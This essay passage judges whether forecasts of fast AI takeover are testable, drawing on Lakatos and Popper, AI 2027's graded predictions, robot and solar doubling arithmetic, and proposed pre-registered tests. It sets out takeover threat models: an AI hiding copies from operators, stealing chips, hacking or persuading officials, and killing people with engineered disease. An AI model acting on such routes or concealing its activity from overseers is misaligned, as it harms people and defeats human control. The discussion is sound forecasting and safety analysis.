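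Later forecasters mostly allowed more time. Amodei predicted in 2024 that powerful AI would compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed scenario in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AIs design robots, convert car factories to build them, and reach about a million robots a month in 2028. The AIs kill nearly everyone with engineered diseases in 2030, when they no longer need human workers. That takeover takes about two and a half years from the arrival of superintelligence, which still counts as fast but is very different from "one lab and a few days".

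In a passage quoted by Epoch AI, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, expects "truly sci-fi technologies" such as molecular nanotechnology a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AIs begins inventing things. She also told 80,000 Hours that there was a pretty good chance of 10,000 years' worth of progress by 2050. The two predictions are compatible because she doesn't specify in the first when the superhuman AIs will arrive.

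In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave a shorter timeline than most of these people. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), he said there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone or something overthrowing the government. In a podcast described in TheZvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he said AI could take over within six to twelve months.

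| Forecaster and year | Claimed speed | Condition | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 1998 | World output doubles every month to every year | Machines can replace human minds at work | Condition not met |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | An AI far surpasses people in weeks or hours, then soon develops decades' worth of technology | The AI can improve itself | AI speeds up AI research, but gradually so far |
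| Yudkowsky, 2013 | Nanotechnology "shortly" after the AI orders custom proteins | Large, quick gains from self-improvement | AlphaFold 2 predicts many protein structures; the later steps remain untested |
| Amodei, 2024 | 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 | Millions of AIs smarter than Nobel Prize winners | Too early to judge |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | About a million robots a month in 2028; takeover in 2030 | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Dates not reached |
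| Cotra, quoted in 2026 | Nanotechnology in a year or two | A vast population of superhuman AIs at work | Condition not met |
| Christiano, 2026 | Takeover possible within 6 to 12 months | AI progress stays very rapid | Period ends between May and November 2027 |

Christiano's forecast has the earliest date, but a 2027 without a takeover wouldn't refute it, because he only said that a takeover was possible. Suppose he had meant a 20% chance and a sceptic had said 1%. Christiano would then have given a year without a takeover an 80% chance and the sceptic 99%, so such a year would favour the sceptic by less than five to four. It would also be hard to tell which part of the forecast had been too fast, since the AI might have been clever enough but held back by slow factories, or might never have become clever enough to try.

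### Which of AI 2027's predictions concern the physical world?

AI 2027 has the best-documented record because its authors made numerical predictions and later graded them. Kokotajlo already had some standing as a forecaster. Scott Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that an earlier Kokotajlo forecast now reads like a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years.

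Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Prediction | Result | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Software |
| Length of coding tasks AIs can finish | 0.66 to 1.04 times the predicted pace, depending on which forecast curve one uses | Software |
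| How much AI speeds up AI research | Behind | Software |
| Leading company's revenue of $18 billion a year | About $20 billion | Money |
| Leading company's value of $500 billion by June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 | Money |
| Growth in computing power | Mostly on pace, with much uncertainty | Partly physical |

Computing power is the only category here that depends directly on how fast people build things. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined the leading company running data centres that drew two gigawatts and building enough to at least double that through 2026. Seven of the fifteen individual predictions were about computing power. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged all fifteen equally, the estimated pace of progress rose from about 65% to 75% of the scenario's, which they put down to the weight this gave to computing power. So computing power was closer to schedule than much of the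 software.

A defender of fast takeover can take some encouragement from this, because builders kept up with a forecast that many people thought was wild. But the forecast for 2025 assumed human builders using chips from human-run factories. It was right about those builders, but its success is little evidence of how fast an AI would build a robot factory, the part of the scenario that matters for a takeover.

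The February grading did not cover robots, because the scenario has the robot boom start in 2028. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, or roughly 45,000 a month. The scenario's million robots a month is about 22 times as many, or between four and five doublings. The comparison is rough, since the scenario's figure also includes humanoid robots and self-driving vehicles.

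The authors did give a reason for expecting such a jump. American factories build about a million cars a month, so the authors supposed that converting a tenth of the factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. People can check that calculation by asking what share of a car factory's equipment could be used to make robots. Today's production figures can't refute the forecast, because they predate the event that is supposed to cause the boom.

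The software part of the forecast has since moved the other way. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, slightly shortened their timelines in August. In November METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The group calculates that if METR is right, AI is speeding up AI research five months ahead of the scenario. According to TheZvi, Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance, so he can't reasonably count it as a successful prediction. Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

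Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario is still far too optimistic about real research. He cites OpenAI's data on its own work, in which the length of tasks that AIs complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implies. Both sides are arguing about when superintelligence will arrive. A group could predict that date exactly and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how long it then takes to build a million robots.

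### Does a view about the end owe predictions about the years before it?

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in 2021 about what would happen before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. In "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano expected AI to visibly transform the economy before that point. He thought world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate.

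Yudkowsky denied that this would happen. He mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, which he said would take three seconds. The three seconds can't cover the whole takeover, since in one of his examples the AI first hides a copy of itself on the internet, steals chips and runs experiments.

He thought Christiano was wrong to expect a technology that is 95% finished to have at least 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that people have, but they don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would expect its operators to catch it, so it would wait to act until it could hide everything. He also expected regulators to keep many useful AIs out of the economy, as they delay vaccines, which people can design in a day but which then take "bureaucratic time rather than technology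 time".

Given these reasons for expecting a threshold, Yudkowsky's account predicts that the years before a takeover will look ordinary. If world output doubled over four years while people stayed in charge, that would be strong evidence against his account.

Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who think of AI as a normal technology, would also expect years of ordinary growth. Such growth counts against Christiano's view once AIs are powerful enough that he would expect a boom. But we can't use it to tell whether the ordinary years will end with an AI building nanomachines or just continue.

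In the vaccine example, he attributed everything after the design to bureaucracy. That fits much of Moderna's schedule, but not the trial's waits for biological processes. Calling those waits bureaucratic assumes that an AI would find a way to avoid them.

A nuclear reactor is a better analogy for his side, and he uses one in both 2013 and 2021. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. At each step the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Fermi ordered one more pull of twelve inches and said this time the level would keep climbing. The neutron level doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes, about a 16,000-fold increase, until he shut the pile down. An hour earlier the pile had been almost critical, and someone watching only its output might have expected it to level off again.

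So a sudden change can follow a long period when little happens. But Fermi had calculated beforehand that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers. He could do this because he understood how neutrons behave in uranium, and the neutron levels he measured as the pile grew matched his expectations. Yudkowsky admits in the 2013 paper that nobody understands intelligence nearly that well, so nobody should expect calculations as exact as Fermi's.

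I think this mostly settles what people must provide when they predict where AI development will end up. They need a theory of the threshold that others can check in other ways, as people could check Fermi's figures for neutrons, but they don't need a forecast for every year. They can also be right to predict that the early years will look dull. A theory about how fast an AI could make molecular machines would likewise need measurements of molecules.

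Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one earlier event on which they disagreed. Later in 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. AIs from two companies reached it in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by at least two to one. But this is evidence about how suddenly AIs improve at mathematics, which doesn't depend on slow physical work such as construction.

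### The case that the programme is progressive

On one reading, fast takeover has become a better theory since 2008 because its advocates now give estimates that critics can check for mistakes. Yudkowsky's "shortly afterward" gave critics little to calculate with. By 2025 Davidson and Hadshar were estimating a first doubling time of about a year for robots, and in 2026 Binder estimated a doubling time of sixteen days for a solar power system. Binder's estimate would change if his plastic film took three times as much energy to make as he thinks, and anyone who knows the relevant chemistry can check that.

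Calculations like these have sometimes been right long before anyone could build the technology. Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel and that gunpowder wouldn't be enough. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI admits that it picked its examples because they succeeded.

This reading doesn't quite fit the history, because the vague claims didn't come first. Hanson had equations for a machine economy in 1998, and in 2000 Freitas published calculations about nanomachines that consume living matter. Recent predictions are better connected to data about real industries. Even now, Binder is the only person Epoch AI can name who has publicly combined a detailed engineering design with explicit assumptions about AI.

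Lakatos also required that observers confirm some of the new predictions, and they have confirmed little of what this programme predicted. The best candidate is protein structure, a problem that the AI in Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario solves on its way to nanotechnology. AlphaFold 2 later largely solved it, sooner than his story suggests and without being able to improve itself or make plans. But AlphaFold needed decades of laboratory data, and predicting a protein's shape is still far from building a factory out of proteins. I count it as one modest success for a programme that is eighteen years old, or twenty-eight if we start with Hanson.

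### The case that it is degenerating

The other reading starts with how defenders respond to the objection that the physical work is slow. A defender may, for instance, switch from robot factories to nanotechnology. If the critic then says that nanotechnology needs years of experiments, the defender can drop new technology altogether. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AIs no cleverer than people could win if they came to outnumber us and have more resources. Each move may be sensible, but if the conclusion survives every change and nobody confirms anything new along the way, the defender looks a lot like Lakatos's physicist asking for another satellite.

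The accusation is partly unfair, because Yudkowsky described a route without factories in 2008 and 2013. In those accounts the AI orders proteins by post, and he said explicitly that it wouldn't have to build chip factories first. So he didn't invent that route to escape the robot figures published in 2025, and a critic who objects that factories are slow has missed his main argument.

The theory's account of intelligence also gives defenders a reason to change the route they propose. Yudkowsky points out that if you push a cadmium rod into a pile of uranium bricks, the bricks won't try to push it back out, but an intelligent agent will look for ways around an obstacle. If a superintelligence would choose the easiest route, defenders ought to consider more than one. Their changes are therefore not ad hoc in Lakatos's third sense, which concerns whether a revision fits the programme's own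 plan.

Advocates can't reasonably change the route to takeover and keep the same deadline. Building robots, designing proteins and persuading people would take different amounts of time, so an advocate who switches from one to another should usually change the forecast too. If the forecast is six months every time, it can't be based on any of the routes.

AI 2027 does rather well by this standard, because it describes a takeover that depends on robots and allows two and a half years for it. The "one lab and a few days" comment does badly, since it gives a deadline before anyone has said what the lab would do each day. Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario is in between, because it gives a delivery time for the proteins but doesn't estimate how many deliveries the AI would need.

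He has also said that critics shouldn't treat any one scenario as essential to his view. In the exchange with Christiano, he told a story about an AI secretly improving itself, then warned that refuting a detail wouldn't refute his view. That's fair when the story is a counterexample, because one possible case is enough to show that small improvements don't always have small effects. But a story that is merely possible isn't evidence that a fast takeover is likely.

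### Do the people who calculate and the strong readers share a programme?

They share something like a hard core, since both believe that a superintelligence could do physical work much faster than people do. For Lakatos, a programme also needs a plan for improving its protective belt. An astronomer who accepted Newton's laws, but whose only explanation whenever a planet left its predicted orbit was that something had pulled it, would have contributed nothing to Newton's programme.

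Binder has a plan of this kind, and he kept making his model more realistic even though each addition slowed the predicted takeover. Someone who holds the strong version of the claim has no reason to do this, because they already know from the forecast how much delay a superintelligence would remove.

If someone found an error in Binder's work and the sixteen days became sixteen years, Binder would have to give up his claim about that system. The strong reader would say that a superintelligence would design a better system whether the answer was sixteen days or sixteen years. Since neither answer would count against the strong reader's view, they can't claim the calculation as support if it turns out to be right.

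I would therefore call them two programmes. The strong reading is degenerating, if it is a programme at all. The calculators have made new predictions about physical speed, but hardly any have been confirmed, so their programme isn't progressive yet by Lakatos's standard. It's also very young, and he would have let them continue as long as they admitted how few of their predictions had been confirmed.

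Some people belong to both groups. In 2013 Yudkowsky asked everyone in the debate, himself included, to write down growth curves precisely enough that historical evidence could refute some of them. That request and his seventy-two-hour delivery time put him with the calculators. But he argued like the strong readers when he blamed bureaucracy for all the delay after a vaccine's design, including the time the biology required.

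## Which commitments would make the claim testable?

When Yudkowsky asked for precise growth curves, he was asking people to say in advance what evidence would prove them wrong. In *Science*, an account of how he arrived at his views on testing, Popper (1957) wanted the same from psychologists. In 1919 he described a child's case to Alfred Adler, who easily explained it with his theory of inferiority feelings, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that Adler had presumably now added this case to it.

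Adler never said what sort of child would count against his theory. Popper concluded that a real test requires people to set criteria for refutation beforehand. Someone who blames human limits for one slow factory after another has the same problem as Adler, but can fix it by committing in advance to what would count against fast takeover.

### What should a defender write down?

A defender of fast takeover should state five things before looking at the results.

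1. The route to takeover, and whether the AI has to build anything on the way.
2. The time people need for each step, split into human-bound, method-bound and law-bound delay.
3. The physical floor for each step, and the methods it assumes.
4. The total time, including when the clock starts and what counts as control.
5. How much AIs weaker than a superintelligence should already shorten some particular process.

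Suppose a defender says that a superintelligence could take control within 180 days by converting car factories to make robots. The figures below are invented and given in days. Each step begins when the previous one ends.

| Step | Time people need | Human-bound | Method-bound | Law-bound | Time claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design the robot | 400 | 370 | 30 | under 1 | 30 |
| Convert the factories | 300 | 220 | 80 | under 1 | 80 |
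| Build the robots | 500 | 430 | 70 | under 1 | 70 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,020 | 180 | under 3 | 180 |

This defender thinks a superintelligence would remove all the human-bound delay, which is 85% of the total, while using only equipment that people can already buy. That leaves a minimum of 180 days for those methods. A critic can test this forecast by checking whether car factories' presses can make robot parts. If they can't, and new presses take 150 days to manufacture, the total rises to at least 250 days and the forecast has failed. If the defender had said only that the 1,200 days reflect human limits, no discovery about presses could have counted against the claim.

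The total also needs a definite start. If it is counted only from the arrival of "real" superintelligence, a defender of the claim can keep moving the start until just before a takeover succeeds. A better start would be when an AI first outscores the best human experts on a list of tasks both sides have agreed on. The finish needs a definition too, because an AI that nobody can switch off may still be years away from running power stations without people.

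Predictions in tonnes, days or robots are easier to interpret than predictions in money. Epoch AI warns that real GDP growth could go down even if full automation made the economy grow explosively in every intuitive sense. Binder avoids GDP for a similar reason, since an industrial explosion would drastically change the prices used to calculate it. As a precedent for physical forecasts, he mentions that in 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief used input-output tables like Binder's to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

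### What should weaker AIs already show?

Engineers can check the 80-day figure for converting factories now. They can't watch a superintelligence remove the other 220 days, but they can see what happens when today's AIs take over some of the work that causes such delays.

Suppose a materials laboratory needs ten days for each round of experiments. Its robots and furnaces run for four days. For the other six, samples wait while people read results, choose the next experiments and book equipment. The defender predicts that handing the planning to an AI will cut a round to five days, and the sceptic predicts nine. They agree beforehand that an average under seven days will count as evidence for the defender. If the defender gave that result an 80% chance and the sceptic gave it 20%, observing it would favour the defender by four to one.

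A prediction of "some improvement" would barely test the claim, because sceptics expect some improvement too. Popper thought a confirmation should count only if people who didn't hold the theory would have expected something else.

The laboratory should use the same robots throughout and choose at random which rounds the AI plans. It should count a round as finished only after someone has checked the results. The staff shouldn't know who planned which round, because if they have heard that the AI's rounds ought to be quicker, they may clear the bench for them and help make the prediction come true. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the oracle whose prophecy set off the events it foretold.

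Even perfect planning would not shorten the four days of robot and furnace time. A defender who thinks a superintelligence would shorten them needs to make a separate prediction about furnaces. A defender who expects almost no change until AIs cross some threshold can decline the laboratory test, but should then offer a way to check whether the threshold exists.

### Changing the route counts as a loss

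Suppose the new presses take 150 days. The defender may say that a superintelligence would skip the robots and design nanomachines. This could be true, but the forecast about car factories has still failed. The defender should count that version of the claim as failed before proposing a new one.

Popper's rules support this way of keeping score. In *Falsifiability* he wrote that people should treat any added auxiliary hypothesis as an attempt to construct a new system, and judge it by whether it would advance knowledge. He also wrote that anyone who changes a definition should re-examine the whole system as if it were new, and he forbade changing the usage of a word without saying so. So a defender who switches to nanomachines needs new steps, a new floor and a new total.

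He also thought people could disregard "the bare appeal to logical derivations to be discovered in the future". One of his targets was Hugo Dingler, who believed that physicists would one day derive the theory of electricity from Newton's theory of gravitation. "A superintelligence would find a way" is a similar appeal. It may turn out to be right, but until someone describes the way, people can't use it to dismiss a failed prediction.

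Popper used Marxism as his example of people refusing to accept that a prediction had failed. He thought Marx's early predictions about the coming revolution were testable and had turned out to be false, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

A defender of the claim can consider several routes from the start and still count evidence for and against it. Suppose the defender imagines 100 equally likely worlds. In 30 of them, a fast takeover would succeed only through robots. In 20 it would succeed only through nanomachines, in another 20 only through hacking and persuasion, and in 10 only through some method nobody has thought of. In the last 20, nothing would work fast enough.

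| Routes ruled out | Worlds left | Worlds with a fast takeover | Confidence in fast takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Robots | 70 | 50 | 71% |
| Robots and nanomachines | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Robots, nanomachines, hacking and persuasion | 30 | 10 | 33% |

Losing one route lowers this defender's confidence by only nine percentage points, so it can be reasonable to stay fairly confident after a failure. But someone who is still 80% confident in the last row of the table must think they should have given the unknown method 80 worlds at the start, eight times as many as they did.

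Binder changed his assumptions openly. The first part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers only current production methods, and a later part allows new ones. His sixteen-day doubling time for a new solar power system therefore doesn't replace his estimate of about a year for an economy using current methods. Someone could show that either figure is wrong without affecting the other.

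### Epoch AI's three steps

In Epoch AI's newsletter in July 2026, JS Denain and Anson Ho proposed a way to produce such estimates. They complained that people had thought a lot about how good AIs might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop.

A forecaster would first choose a technology and define it concretely. One proposed example is a probe that lands in a new star system, builds copies of itself from local materials, and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. The forecaster would then state assumptions about AI, such as how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what machines they control. For instance, each AI might be able to replace any remote worker while running on one H100, an Nvidia chip. Finally, the forecaster would estimate how long those AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they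 would need, and vary the assumptions to see how the answer changes.

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg have already analysed the engineering of space probes, using a design from the 1980s and a procedure for taking planets apart. They argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. Denain and Ho want people to add AI to this kind of analysis by estimating how much sooner a technology would arrive if many human-level AIs worked on it, and how much sooner if each worked a hundred times as fast.

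They know that detailed plans for future technology have a mixed reputation, but they cite some successes. Arthur C. Clarke proposed, about nineteen years early, that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay signals around most of the world. They also think their task is easier than ordinary forecasting, because they mainly want to show that a plausible engineering path exists, given enough resources, rather than predict when someone will follow it. This argument only partly applies to a six-month takeover forecast, because the forecast includes a deadline.

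Denain and Ho argue that we can set a minimum for what a superintelligence could do by modeling less capable AIs. They imagine a billion AIs, each at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If those AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter ones surely could too. This is their answer to the objection that people can't predict a superintelligence's engineering plans, just as a chess beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves.

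A minimum for ability gives a maximum for time. Let t_E be the time the expert-level AIs would need, t_S the time a superintelligence would need, and t_L the law-bound time. Then

t_L ≤ t_S ≤ t_E

If t_E is four months, the technology can be developed within a six-month forecast, and nobody has to model a superintelligence to show it. If t_L is eight months, the forecast fails, however intelligent the AI is. Often neither number will settle the matter. If t_E is four years and t_L is one day, for example, six months falls between them, and the two sides can then ask what would take up the four years. If the AIs would spend three of those years testing prototypes one after another, the forecast's defender has to explain why a superintelligence would need fewer prototypes or could test them faster. Denain and Ho say that a negative result would therefore still be useful, since it would help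 identify what people disagree about.

This is a good answer to the objection, but it works only if the smarter AIs have everything that the expert-level ones have. A misaligned AI hiding from its operators might have a few thousand copies and no laboratory, so it could take longer than t_E for a billion AIs working openly. The billion AIs also need computers. If each ran on one H100, they would fill ten thousand data centres the size of Colossus when it opened, so the defender may have to include the time needed to build those too.

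### From a million robots to ten billion

Suppose a defender thinks a superintelligence would take control by building up a workforce of ten billion robots, starting from one million. The stock has to grow 10,000-fold, which takes

log₂(10,000) = 13.3 doublings

| Doubling time | Time to reach ten billion robots |
|---|---|
| 1 year | About 13 years |
| 16 days | About 7 months |
| 2.3 days | 30 days |

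The one-year figure is roughly what Davidson and Hadshar expect for the first doubling. The sixteen-day figure comes from Binder's solar power design, and robots might well be slower.

Learning would probably shorten the doubling time as the stock grows. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the stock. If it takes one, the first doubling would last a year, the second six months and the third three months, and the whole build-up would take about two years. If it takes five, the build-up would take 8.3 years. Even in the faster case, finishing in 30 days would require the first doubling to take no more than 15 days.

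Anyone who claims the whole process could happen in a month therefore has to reject a stated assumption, name a faster technology, or drop the build-up from the scenario.

The defender might reject an assumption by saying that the AI needs fewer robots. If the number of robots doubles every sixteen days, one million would become about 3.7 million in a month. People could check whether 3.7 million would be enough by counting the jobs that keep power stations, mines and chip factories running. The defender could instead say that the AI would start with more robots, but to reach ten billion in a month at that rate, it would need about 2.7 billion, which somebody would have to build first.

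For a faster technology, the defender could turn to an idea from a reader of Davidson and Hadshar, who proposed biorobots formed by merging huge numbers of small, fast-breeding creatures. The reader said that fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days. At those rates, the 13.3 doublings from a million biorobots to 10 billion would take 13 to 40 days, so a month might be possible. However, if each biorobot weighs 50 kg, the first million weigh 50,000 tonnes. Starting from one kilogram of flies would take 39 doublings, or 39 to 117 days, and the AI would also have to feed what would eventually be 500 million tonnes of insects. Biologists could start by testing whether tissue from thousands of small animals can merge into one working leg.

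### Takeover with little construction

The remaining choice is to say that the AI wouldn't need the robots. It might break into computers that control weapons or money, or persuade officials and officers to do what it wants. It would only have to get control of the factories and armies that people have already built.

Evidence that construction is slow barely tests this claim, because the time needed to build a mine makes hardly any difference to how quickly an AI could steal a password. Defenders who take this view also have little need to claim that a superintelligence would escape human limits, at least where factories are concerned, because their forecast doesn't require factories to be built quickly.

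A defender can legitimately switch to this claim if they say they are doing so. If the robot forecast has failed, it still counts as a failed forecast. If nobody has tested it yet, the defender can withdraw it, but can't keep citing fast robot growth as part of the case. The new forecast needs its own evidence, such as how often AIs get into well-defended computer systems, how soon people notice and disconnect them, and whether people persuaded by an AI stay persuaded after talking to their colleagues. Some delays that depend on people would now limit the AI itself. For example, it can't win a cabinet vote before the cabinet meets.

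A defender should define control by saying whether the deadline is for commanding people or for no longer needing them. An AI that ruled by hacking and persuasion might take over within days and still depend on people to repair its power lines. If it killed those people in the first month, it would need robots to replace them, and the forecast would again have to include building those robots.

### What should sceptics commit to?

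Admiral William Leahy told President Truman, speaking "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never work. Binder tells this story to warn people against dismissing an industrial explosion because it sounds strange. Leahy was wrong, but his prediction was specific enough for one explosion to disprove it. If a sceptic says that some bottleneck will prevent a fast takeover, without naming it, the claim is harder to disprove and less informative.

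Sceptics should name the delays they think nobody can remove, say how long each one lasts, and state what result would change their minds. They should also say whether each delay would affect an AI that ignored the law and didn't mind hurting people, because many familiar delays wouldn't.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes a passage in which Narayanan and Kapoor say that in a broad set of fields, people adopt AI decades after it is invented, largely for safety reasons. Their example is a tool from Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

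A misaligned AI probably wouldn't share the hospitals' caution, so a sceptic can't assume it would also wait decades. But Epic's tests hadn't revealed how badly the tool would do with other hospitals' patients, and an AI might be equally wrong about whether its plan for a takeover would work outside a simulation. A sceptic who relies on this argument could estimate how long such mistakes take to find. They could also agree to reconsider if AIs became able to predict, from internal tests alone, which medical tools would fail in hospitals.

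Sceptics who think some jobs will always need people should say what share of the work those jobs make up. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. Twentyfold growth is 4.3 doublings, which would take more than four years at one doubling a year. The shortage of people would therefore come too late to stop a six-month takeover unless growth was far faster. Sceptics have a better argument if people would refuse to do the remaining tasks for an AI that had seized power, but they should state that claim about human behaviour explicitly.

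Binder also thinks that the time people take to adopt new technology would only delay an industrial explosion. He calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error, since nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That's fair for his question, but a forecast of takeover within six months is measured from the arrival of superintelligence, so a three-year delay would be six times as long as the forecast period. A sceptic can reasonably name adoption as a bottleneck, provided they explain why the AI would have to wait for people to adopt it.

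The rule about changing routes applies to sceptics too. If someone says that no new chip factory can open in under a year, and one then opens in nine months, that version of their argument has failed. They may then argue that the shortage of robots matters more, but only after recording that the first argument failed.

### Five possible tests

The tests below are meant to decide between a defender who expects AIs and robots to bring each process close to its floor and a sceptic who expects most of the delay to remain. The thresholds are suggestions, and both sides should agree on their own before anyone starts measuring. The wafer test has to hold output constant, because a half-empty plant has short queues anyway. The time counted for a chip factory should include making its machines, because otherwise a builder could pass the test by buying them in advance. The durations in the last two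 rows are estimates for automated industries, because no solar industry or stock of robots yet expands without human workers.

| Process | Duration now | Floor | Result that counts against the defender | Result that counts against the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a lot of wafers through an existing chip plant | 60 days, in an example based on a German plant | 18 days with the same machines | AI scheduling leaves the average above 40 days | The average falls below 25 days with no loss of output |
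| Building a large chip factory | About 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States | No good estimate | AI-planned projects with no permit delays and round-the-clock crews still take over 15 months | A factory starts production within 9 months |
| Running the large trial of a vaccine | 144 days for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | About 3 months with the same doses and follow-up | AIs find no early sign that reliably predicts safety and protection | An early blood test predicts both well enough to replace the two-month follow-up |
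| Doubling a solar power system | About 17 months with today's panels | 16 days with the plastic-film design | The film takes three times the expected energy to make, or fails outdoors within weeks | A pilot system repays its energy within two weeks and lasts a year |
| Doubling a stock of robots | About a year for the first doubling | No good estimate | An AI-run robot factory needs over six months to make the equipment for a second one | It makes that equipment within two weeks |
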